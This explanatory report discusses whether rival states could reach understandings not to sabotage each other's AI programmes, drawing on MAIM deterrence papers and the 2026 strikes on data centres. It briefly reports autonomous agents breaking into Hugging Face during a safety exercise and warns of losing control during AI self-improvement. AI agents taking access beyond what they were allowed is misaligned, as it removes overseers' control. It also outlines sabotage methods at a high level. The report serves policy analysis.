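# Informal understandings not to attack AI programmes

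## What would an understanding not to attack AI programmes consist of?

An AI programme is the people, models, chips, data centres and power supply that a company or state uses to develop advanced AI. A non-attack understanding would be a shared expectation among rivals, spoken or not, that none of them will damage or disrupt another's programme. The idea is still hypothetical. Writers who discuss similar ideas mostly have the United States and China in mind, but the definition also allows for more than two parties, and for companies as well as governments.

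Researchers have so far written much more about attack than about restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that states will deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a standoff the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher treat much the same standoff as one of four possible futures and are unsure that it would be stable. Neither paper is neutral, since Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to be believable, while Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide halt to frontier AI. However, their lists of what a saboteur would target largely agree, and a promise not to attack would have to protect the same things.

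### The parts of an AI programme

An attacker could single out six parts of a programme, by methods that one or both of these works describe.

| Part | What it is | How a rival could damage or disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that make up a finished model | An insider or hacker alters them |
| Training runs | The long computations that produce the weights from data | Attackers poison the data or corrupt the calculations, so that the finished model disappoints |
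| Chips and their supply | Specialised processors, and the few factories able to make them | Attackers make chips fail more often, or tamper with a factory |
| Data centres | The buildings that house the chips, with their cooling and networks | Hackers stop the cooling, or missiles hit the building |
| Power | Grid connections and nearby power stations | Hackers or missiles cut the supply |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and technicians | Foreign agents extort them into doing the damage themselves |

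These parts depend on one another, so a promise that protected only some of them might protect very little. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* explains that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data centre even if its servers are intact.

Some parts are also easier to restore or replace than others. Weights are files, so an owner with a copy elsewhere can restore them. After Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. But AWS said in September that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the damaged facilities. Chips are harder to replace, especially for a country that cannot freely buy them. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, which housed supercomputers built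 on American-designed Nvidia processors. Russia has had trouble obtaining such chips since 2022, though Mint calls the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

### From spying to bombing

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges hostile acts on a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence officers read developers' workplace messages or break into their phones. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. Training gives unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, so the victim may blame a bug. Higher up are open cyberattacks that knock out cooling systems or power plants and delete code, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. At the top are mass attacks on data centres, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

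The evidence for the different rungs is uneven. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes a physical attack in which drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. But Iran launched those drones during a wider war, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a data centre in peacetime to slow a rival's AI. On covert sabotage, both 2025 works argue by analogy, chiefly with the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

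A promise could cover covert sabotage and anything more severe, but leave out espionage. Spying may calm a rivalry, because a government that can see what its rival is building has less reason to assume the worst. Barnett and Scher suggest that relatively weak security might even be useful, provided it still keeps others from stealing the models. They were describing a standoff maintained by threats, in which each side must detect a dangerous project in time to stop it. The reasoning seems to apply here too, since a state that has given up sabotage will still want to know whether its rival is exploiting its restraint. Governments also spy on one another constantly, and including a promise they would break almost immediately would make the rest of the agreement less credible.

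Exempting espionage makes a ban on sabotage harder to police, because the two often begin with the same break-in. An intruder who can read the files of a training cluster may also be able to change them, and the owner who finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage.

Theft is hard to classify. The ladder puts stolen model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can carry on working, though it loses its lead. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, has much the same effect. An account published by Fudan University describes a 2026 memorandum in which the White House science office accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. An understanding confined to sabotage would not cover either practice,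 and the victims would have to keep resisting them by other means.

### Forms the promise could take

Take two imaginary rivals, Arden and Borea, each with hackers able to shut down the cooling at the other's largest AI data centre.

In a tacit understanding, each government infers a rule from the other's conduct without either saying anything, so they may infer different rules. During a border crisis, for example, Arden leaves its access to Borea's AI systems unused. Borea's engineers, who found the intrusion months earlier, notice this, and Borea holds back too. Borea might conclude that the power station next door is also safe, when Arden was only saving its access for a more serious crisis.

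Two states can put the rule into words without negotiating, by making matching unilateral statements. Suppose Arden's president says in a speech that her country will not disrupt civilian AI data centres, and within days Borea's foreign ministry publishes a nearly identical sentence about commercial ones. Neither state has formally promised the other anything, and they haven't settled whether "civilian" and "commercial" cover the same buildings.

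A private assurance can be more exact. For example, Borea's national security adviser might tell his counterpart on a secure line that Borea will not attack a particular training run and expects the same restraint in return. Both can speak frankly because no voter or ally is listening. But because so few people know about the promise, hardly anyone would notice if a later government dropped it.

A political commitment is a stated promise between governments that is not legally binding. Arden and Borea might publish a one-page commitment after a summit, each promising not to damage the other's AI data centres or the power plants that supply them. Leaders already make such commitments on other subjects. China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Vladimir Putin said that it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump,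 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A treaty between Arden and Borea would place legal duties on both. It might list the protected sites, require each side to update its list every January, and set a notice period for withdrawal.

No announced non-attack understanding on AI, in any of these forms, was known by early December 2026. The Shenzhen declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did agree at Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers how armed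 forces use AI and does not address what they may do to a rival's programme.

Two other recent agreements are further from an understanding not to attack AI programmes. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports a declaration of 15 November in which the United States and nine partners undertook to protect AI supply chains together, but that is a pact among allies. The accord between the White House and American AI companies concerns internal controls and outside auditors; iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* covered its next steps in December. A hidden understanding is still possible, because tacit restraint and private assurances leave no public record.

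### What any version must settle

A one-sentence promise leaves most of its terms undefined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that after the Shenzhen agreement on human control, the two governments still had to decide which military operations count as major. A non-attack understanding would raise more questions of this sort.

**Who is bound.** A government can commit its armed forces and intelligence services to an understanding. It is less clear that it can commit its allies, hackers it tolerates, or software that escapes a company's control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A promise between two states also leaves every other state free to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a project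 is in danger if any rival finds it intolerable. On that view, a deal between Arden and Borea would remove one of several threats.

An understanding would have to settle which sites it covers, and a list made for civil protection would serve badly. Russia's digital ministry, for example, has approved protective measures based on three grades of critical facility, as The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* reported in October 2026. The top grade is for sites whose damage would interrupt government functions for at least an hour, the middle grade for those that support important regional or industrial systems, and the lowest for corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt the company. A private laboratory's main training cluster could well fall in the lowest grade, though a foreign rival might think it the most important building in the country.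 Hendrycks and colleagues would instead separate destabilising AI projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, but the same machines can often do both jobs.

Computing sites abroad complicate the matter further. Chinese organisations rent computing power in foreign data centres, and several American companies run sites in the Middle East. A promise that covers only each side's own territory would leave out those sites, while one that covers programmes wherever they run would require each side to know who is using which machines, and companies guard that information.

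An understanding would need to specify which acts it forbids. A ban on causing damage might cover a drone that misses another target and damages a data centre, while a ban on deliberate targeting would not. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* could not establish whether the drone that damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, had narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. The understanding would also need to mention economic measures, if only to exclude them. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. Like sabotage, such limits are meant to hold back a Chinese programme, but Washington would be very unlikely to accept a text that forbade them.

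**An understanding could lapse in war or continue to apply.** On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they would treat 18 American companies as "legitimate targets" for suspected support of US intelligence, communications and AI, according to the Asia Society. A promise limited to peacetime would not have protected those companies. A promise that held in wartime would require a government to spare a data centre that it believes is helping its enemy fight, which is a lot to expect. Governments might well prefer to limit the promise to peacetime or leave the point vague, but vagueness is risky if one side thinks the protection still holds once fighting starts.

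**Whether it is conditional.** The mildest condition is reciprocity, under which Arden holds back for as long as Borea does. Under a stricter condition, the understanding would last only while Borea stays short of some line in AI development. Barnett and Scher, discussing lines that might trigger sabotage, give the example of training a model with advanced cyber abilities. They add that the other side must be able to monitor such a line and know about it beforehand. A condition like this would leave Arden free to attack in the case it fears most, when a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that Arden could no longer resist or punish its holder. A frightened government might insist on that freedom. But Borea would most want protection in the same case, so it would have reason to question the promise's value.

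### How it differs from a limit on AI development

A condition of that kind makes a non-attack understanding more like a promise to limit or slow AI development. Under a pure non-attack understanding, Arden may build whatever it likes, as fast as it likes, and Borea agrees not to attack its programme. A limit on development, by contrast, restricts what each government allows at home.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) opens with such a limit, under which each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The same article requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by the others to prevent such development in states outside the treaty. Depending on what counts as reasonable,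 that clause could permit the interference that a non-attack understanding rules out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes formal understandings not to fortify data centres, so that each side's programme stays open to sabotage. The model is the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences. Parties to such a deal would not promise to refrain from attacking each other's programmes.

A non-attack understanding might still help bring about limits on AI development. Barnett and Scher list "mechanisms for credible non-aggression" among the things that could help rivals move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, though they pose this as a research question and do not say what the mechanisms would be. They also say that such reassurance might not produce limits, because even if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither was seeking a decisive advantage,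 both might still rush to build superintelligence for the economic gains.

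## Why might a state attack a rival's AI programme?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, gives two reasons why a state might attack a rival's AI programme. The rival might build superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system, which could then endanger other countries as well as its own. Economic gain can explain why rivals hurry to build advanced AI, but a government would need a stronger reason, such as these, to attack another country's programme.

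### Two fears

The fear of dominance is mainly about weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons its rivals could not match, which might include missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Nobody could punish the United States for breaking its word once its lead was decisive.

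On this view, the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI, not from how advanced either one is. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a dangerous gap to open through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about fitting a decade of research into a year. At that pace, a country six months behind would lack discoveries that would once have taken five years.

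A recursion could also lead to loss of control, because AI systems would be designing their successors with little human supervision. This could happen even if the country running the project had good intentions, so its allies would also have reason to worry, and a promise not to dominate anyone would not reduce the fear of an accident.

A government frightened by a rival's AI would not necessarily attack. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two hypothetical countries, one leading in AI and one permanently behind. The trailing country can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually, the trailing country has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate the disadvantages of waiting. If AI improves abruptly, so that a small lead soon becomes decisive, waiting may look worse than fighting.

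A state that fears domination by a rival has reason to attack the rival's AI programme only if it also believes the attack will work. Suppose Borea trails Arden, counts domination by Arden as a loss of 100, and expects to lose 50 through retaliation and reduced trade if it strikes. If Borea puts the chance of domination at 20 per cent, its expected loss from waiting is 20, which is less than the loss from the strike alone. If it puts the chance at 90 per cent, its expected loss from waiting is 90. A strike that cut the chance to 20 per cent would bring its total expected loss to 70, so Borea would attack. But a strike that only delayed Arden, and left the chance at 60 per cent, would bring the total to 110, so Borea would do better to wait.

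RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a bleaker result. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, although both would gain more by cooperating. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round they sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. These results depend on the gains and losses that the author assumes, so they are not evidence that real governments see the choice this way.

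There is some evidence that in early 2026 neither the United States nor China expected to fall seriously behind in AI soon. Mazarr judged in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from about that time, that American officials thought they were ahead and could stay there. He added that most reports on Chinese official thinking agreed that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not think a moment of serious strategic disadvantage was approaching.

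### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects hostilities to build up in the order of its ladder, from espionage to mass attacks. Spying comes first because a government has to know what its rival is building before it can judge the project dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that spies and military hackers would need little excuse to start, since their job is to watch a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake.

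Covert sabotage puts the victim under less pressure to retaliate, since it may not know it was attacked. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) gives examples that need no hacking, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection.

An open cyberattack also warns the rival that it has gone too far and that worse may follow. Physical strikes send the same warning but carry a much higher risk of war. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across the continent with an electromagnetic pulse. He thinks China is less likely to use the more extreme methods.

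On the lower rungs, the attacker tries to make the AI project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The top rung includes targets unrelated to AI. Threatening these is deterrence by punishment, which is meant to leave the rival country worse off even if its project succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two, provided that the threat is credible.

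Climbing slowly gives the rival chances to back down, and lets an attacker find out whether mild measures are enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several ways to keep the climb under control:

- Governments would make clear in advance which projects they might sabotage and how they would escalate.
- Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.
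- States would give one another some view into their data centres, including through inspections.

One proposal is to leave data centres unfortified, because a rival that can still hack a project has less need to bomb it.

The paper presents MAIM as a deterrence dynamic that states are already approaching, and proposes ways to keep it stable. It does not advocate attacks, but Hendrycks and Khoja accept that one could be justified. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI by themselves. A threat deters only if someone is prepared to carry it out, so anyone who favours this kind of deterrence has to accept some risk of attack.

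### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests the argument on a case in which the United States leads and China is the potential attacker. He breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming the claims before it are true.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead in automated research could grow into military dominance | Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
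| China will therefore attack, and delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The United States may think China is bluffing, or carry on in protected sites |

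Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He separates this descriptive conclusion from a normative one, that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under a continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept either conclusion and reject the other.

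These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and their meaning depends on his definitions. Delaney counts China as attacking only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. His numbers put the chance of that at about 42 per cent, yet he later describes the 25 per cent as the chance of a delay of that length. The lower figure makes more sense as the chance that attacks cause the delay and the United States then gives way. It also excludes cases in which the threat alone is enough and no attack happens. Delaney acknowledges this possibility, suggesting that an American government that expected to be attacked and then back down might decide not to race, at least not visibly.

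Delaney had been more openly doubtful in an earlier article with Peter Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line. The victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, keeps enough weapons to hit back and can be confident that they will do terrible damage. People control the weapons, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage lacks the clear line, the visibility, the certainty about who is responsible and the shared understanding. They are unsure whether a country could still hit back after an AI attack, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether people would keep control of advanced AI.

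Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, as they say the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a rival even if nobody could prove who was responsible. This answers the doubts about retaliation and proof of responsibility well, but it makes two of the others more serious, because the state has to know when to act and be able to stop the project.

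Wildeford and Delaney also question whether anyone would believe the threat. In 2018 the United States declared in a review of its nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. So China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM would require them to change their minds about both. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

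### Would sabotage work?

How long an attack would delay a rival depends on what it damages. If an attack corrupts a training run, the developer loses the work done since its last good copy of the model. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference and go back to a version saved before it began. If an intruder spoiled a run on day 40, for example, the developer might restart it from day 30. A subtle fault could go unnoticed for longer and destroy more work.

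Malware that breaks machines does more lasting harm, but it may not reach enough of them. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips may vary in design and be housed in sites run by several companies, which would make it harder to reach them all. Operators who spotted the malware could also switch off the power before it spread.

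Longer delays would require more drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, although that would not stop chips already in use. Delaney thinks that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set American AI back by years. But if China did this, its use of nuclear weapons against the United States would be a greater concern than the delay to AI.

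MIRI's essay also draws on exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both programmes. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which hacking, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. The games also reflect what players and organisers believe about sabotage rather than its real effects.

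Even a short delay could be valuable to an attacker that is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month interruption to American work might have wiped out the American lead, if the United States did not slow China down in return.

A state might achieve the same end more quietly by stealing its rival's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model's weights, and a government that can copy the leader's model has less reason to destroy it. Delaney adds that China might still fall behind for lack of chips to run the copies. A reader replying to the Wildeford article argued that stealing weights is a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, a non-attack understanding that didn't cover theft might be easier to keep, because each side would have a less violent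 way to catch up.

Writers disagree about how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics in general, argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Both arguments could be right, because destroying a country's capacity for AI is a much bigger task than interrupting its leading project.

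The interruption might not last, though. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million processors dedicated to AI. Losing even the largest site would leave a great many of them running. The delay would then depend on how quickly the developer could bring scattered chips together to resume the work. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking a similar measure, which is how long computing capacity takes to become available after a government decides to mobilise it for a national purpose. Wildeford and Delaney expect dispersal to become easier, as training and research depend less on any one location. A strike on a building would also leave intact any better methods the researchers had already developed.

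Sabotage could reduce a model's value without stopping its development. Delaney suggests China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the finished model with military work, the use China fears most.

Defenders could also protect their sites better. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would take so much time and money that the country would become less competitive. A believable threat might therefore slow a rival even if nobody carried it out. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would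 remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

AI may also change the balance between hackers and defenders. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists hoped. He thinks a shortage of human experts has been the main limit, and that AI will ease it. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part, fits his expectation, but it does not show that a government could hold back a well-defended programme for months. Defenders will also have AI. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult.

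The case for attacking is therefore weaker than the fears that motivate it. The methods least likely to start a war seem to cause only a short or uncertain delay, and a government would have to risk far more to cause a long one.

### The promise inside the threat

MAIM contains a promise as well as a threat, although writers usually treat it as a threat. If Borea were going to attack Arden's programme whatever Arden did, Arden would gain nothing by holding back. The threat can therefore influence Arden only if Arden believes Borea will leave its programme alone as long as Arden does not bid for dominance. When both sides make the same threat, they have a conditional non-attack understanding, even if neither says so.

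That promise may be worth little to the state that receives it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its AI development to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would have lost from the sabotage. Arden therefore has a reason to comply only if the promise protects much of its work. Hendrycks and Khoja try to allow for such protection by tying the threat to especially risky activities, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a country could continue with less dangerous AI research.

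A recursion is hard to define precisely enough for this purpose. If AI does a tenth of a company's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, no single step looks like a bid for dominance. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, worries about this kind of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

A company might also cross the line without meaning to. MIRI notes that a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers cannot reliably predict how good a new model will be. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

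Drawing the line at a recursion may also leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, months or years would pass between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while Abecassis thinks it could happen much faster. An earlier line would give more warning but would also rule out more of the ordinary work that makes the promise worth having.

The emphasis on the gap between countries creates a further problem. If Borea's programme stalls, perhaps because it cannot buy chips, Arden's lead grows even though Arden has changed nothing. Borea may then think Arden is seeking dominance. Arden cannot be sure of meeting a condition that limits its lead, because the size of that lead depends partly on Borea.

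Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has seemed willing to test the limit. Delaney similarly points out that NATO countries have no exact rule for when to shoot down a Russian aircraft near them. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend that governments keep talking, so that each learns how the other would react to particular developments.

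However, vagueness works better for a threat than for a promise. If Arden is unsure where the line is, it may stay well back from it, which is what Borea wants. But Arden also wants to know what it can safely do, and it cannot learn that from a vague line. If it comes to think Borea might attack anyway, it has reason to hide its work or protect its data centres, and Borea could easily mistake either step for preparation to race ahead.

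MIRI would set the threshold for an attack much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but the aim would be to prevent advanced AI altogether, in keeping with the institute's support for a halt. A promise not to attack would then protect much less than the one Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

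Mazarr proposes that the United States and China make formal, unconditional commitments not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, which he describes as a mirror image of MAIM. Because he thinks the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, he would also have the United States disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and keep pace in development. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and his proposal depends on this. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change the calculation by making one side fear strategic defeat. That side would then have the strongest reason to break its pledge.

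## Are data centres treated as off limits in war?

Data centres are not treated as off limits in practice. During wars in 2026, Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf, and Ukraine attacked others in Russia. The law of armed conflict protects data centres only if they are civilian, and a data centre can lose that status if an army starts using it.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Some hit buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* reports that Amazon at first said "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. On 3 March, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had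 damaged it. It said the attacks had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires had done further damage.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", so that customers can carry on in one zone if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The zones in a region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of one another, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. That distance protects against a local fire or a failed generator, but not against an air attack on the whole area. The same article describes an internal Amazon document that differs slightly from the public statement. It records a direct hit on one Dubai building, which put 14 server racks out of use, and an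 indirect hit with a smaller fire at another.

Amazon's word "objects" left open whether anyone had aimed at the company. The Revolutionary Guards soon claimed responsibility, and Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security finds it unclear how bombing a building could reveal this. RUSI suggests more plausible motives, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. The claim and the direct hits together make deliberate targeting likely in the UAE, although an armed force might also claim a lucky hit. The evidence for Bahrain is weaker, because the drone there may have had another target.

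Iranian threats soon extended beyond Amazon. The Intercept (2026) describes a list, labelled "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", of sites run by Microsoft, Google and others. The list shows which companies Iran was willing to threaten, but it is not evidence that Iran hit a Microsoft site.

Drone activity disrupted Amazon's sites in Bahrain again on 24 March, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports damage to a second Amazon site there in April. Iran may not have been the only country to hit data centres in this war. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

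On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon did not comment. Nobody could check the claim by looking for an outage, because the region had already been offline for months. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* still reported as fact in September that cruise missiles had struck the site, and attributed only the claim that it was destroyed to Iranian state media.

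The confirmed damage is serious even without the missiles. In mid-September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each. It does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

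### How far the case applies to AI programmes

A small number of drones disabled much of a leading company's computing in two countries for more than six months. A developer would probably lose far less time by restoring an earlier copy of a corrupted training run. AI data centres are also easier targets than the cloud sites that Iran hit because they are much larger, and they cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to the Wall Street Journal report. But a developer in a country at peace might rebuild faster than Amazon, which was trying to make repairs in a war zone while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was disrupted.

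The case is much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack a rival's frontier AI programme in peacetime. Amazon's buildings were cloud sites in third countries, and Iran, already under bombardment, complained that the sites helped its enemies fight. That motive differs from fear of a rival's superintelligence.

Ukraine's attacks on the Russian company Yandex in October 2026 did more direct harm to AI computing. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported that a drone strike completely halted the data centre, in Sasovo. According to Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026), Yandex said drones had also disabled part of a site in the Kaluga region and taken one near Vladimir offline. Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. In a Politico article reproduced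 in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, a senior official said Ukraine wanted to show that both sides could carry out such attacks.

The war in Ukraine is a warning that restraint based on reciprocity can end once one side attacks. Ukraine seems to have lost any reluctance to hit data centres after Russia attacked Ukrainian ones. But Ukraine's strikes took place during a long war and reportedly aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. They are not evidence that Ukraine was trying to slow Russian AI.

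### How operators and Gulf governments responded

Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, did so overnight and reported full service the next day. The UAE usually has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data, but it let some of them send data abroad while Amazon made repairs.

Officials there have also discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them. EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, adds that the UAE may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. OpenAI was to be the campus's first tenant, but it had not signed a lease by September.

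Most companies have stayed. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Microsoft is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft and Amazon both plan to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. Iran has continued to threaten such projects. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

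Such measures conflict with the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to leave data centres unfortified. But the UAE has an ordinary reason to protect its sites, since Iran is less than 200 miles away. An understanding not to attack AI programmes would probably have to allow such defences, at least until people within range of attack had reason to trust it.

### What existing law forbids

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, except in self-defence if an armed attack occurs (Article 51) or with the Security Council's authorisation. A missile strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime would therefore be illegal unless one of these exceptions applied. An attacker that feared a rival's future superintelligence would have to claim self-defence against an attack that nobody had launched and perhaps nobody had planned. Few other governments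 would be likely to accept that argument.

Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may attack. It binds aggressor and victim equally, so Just Security could examine the Amazon strikes without deciding whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE or Bahrain.

A building is a lawful target only if it is a military objective. Otherwise it is a civilian object. To be a military objective, it must make "an effective contribution to military action", and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the same rule binds states outside the protocol, including Iran and the United States, as customary law.

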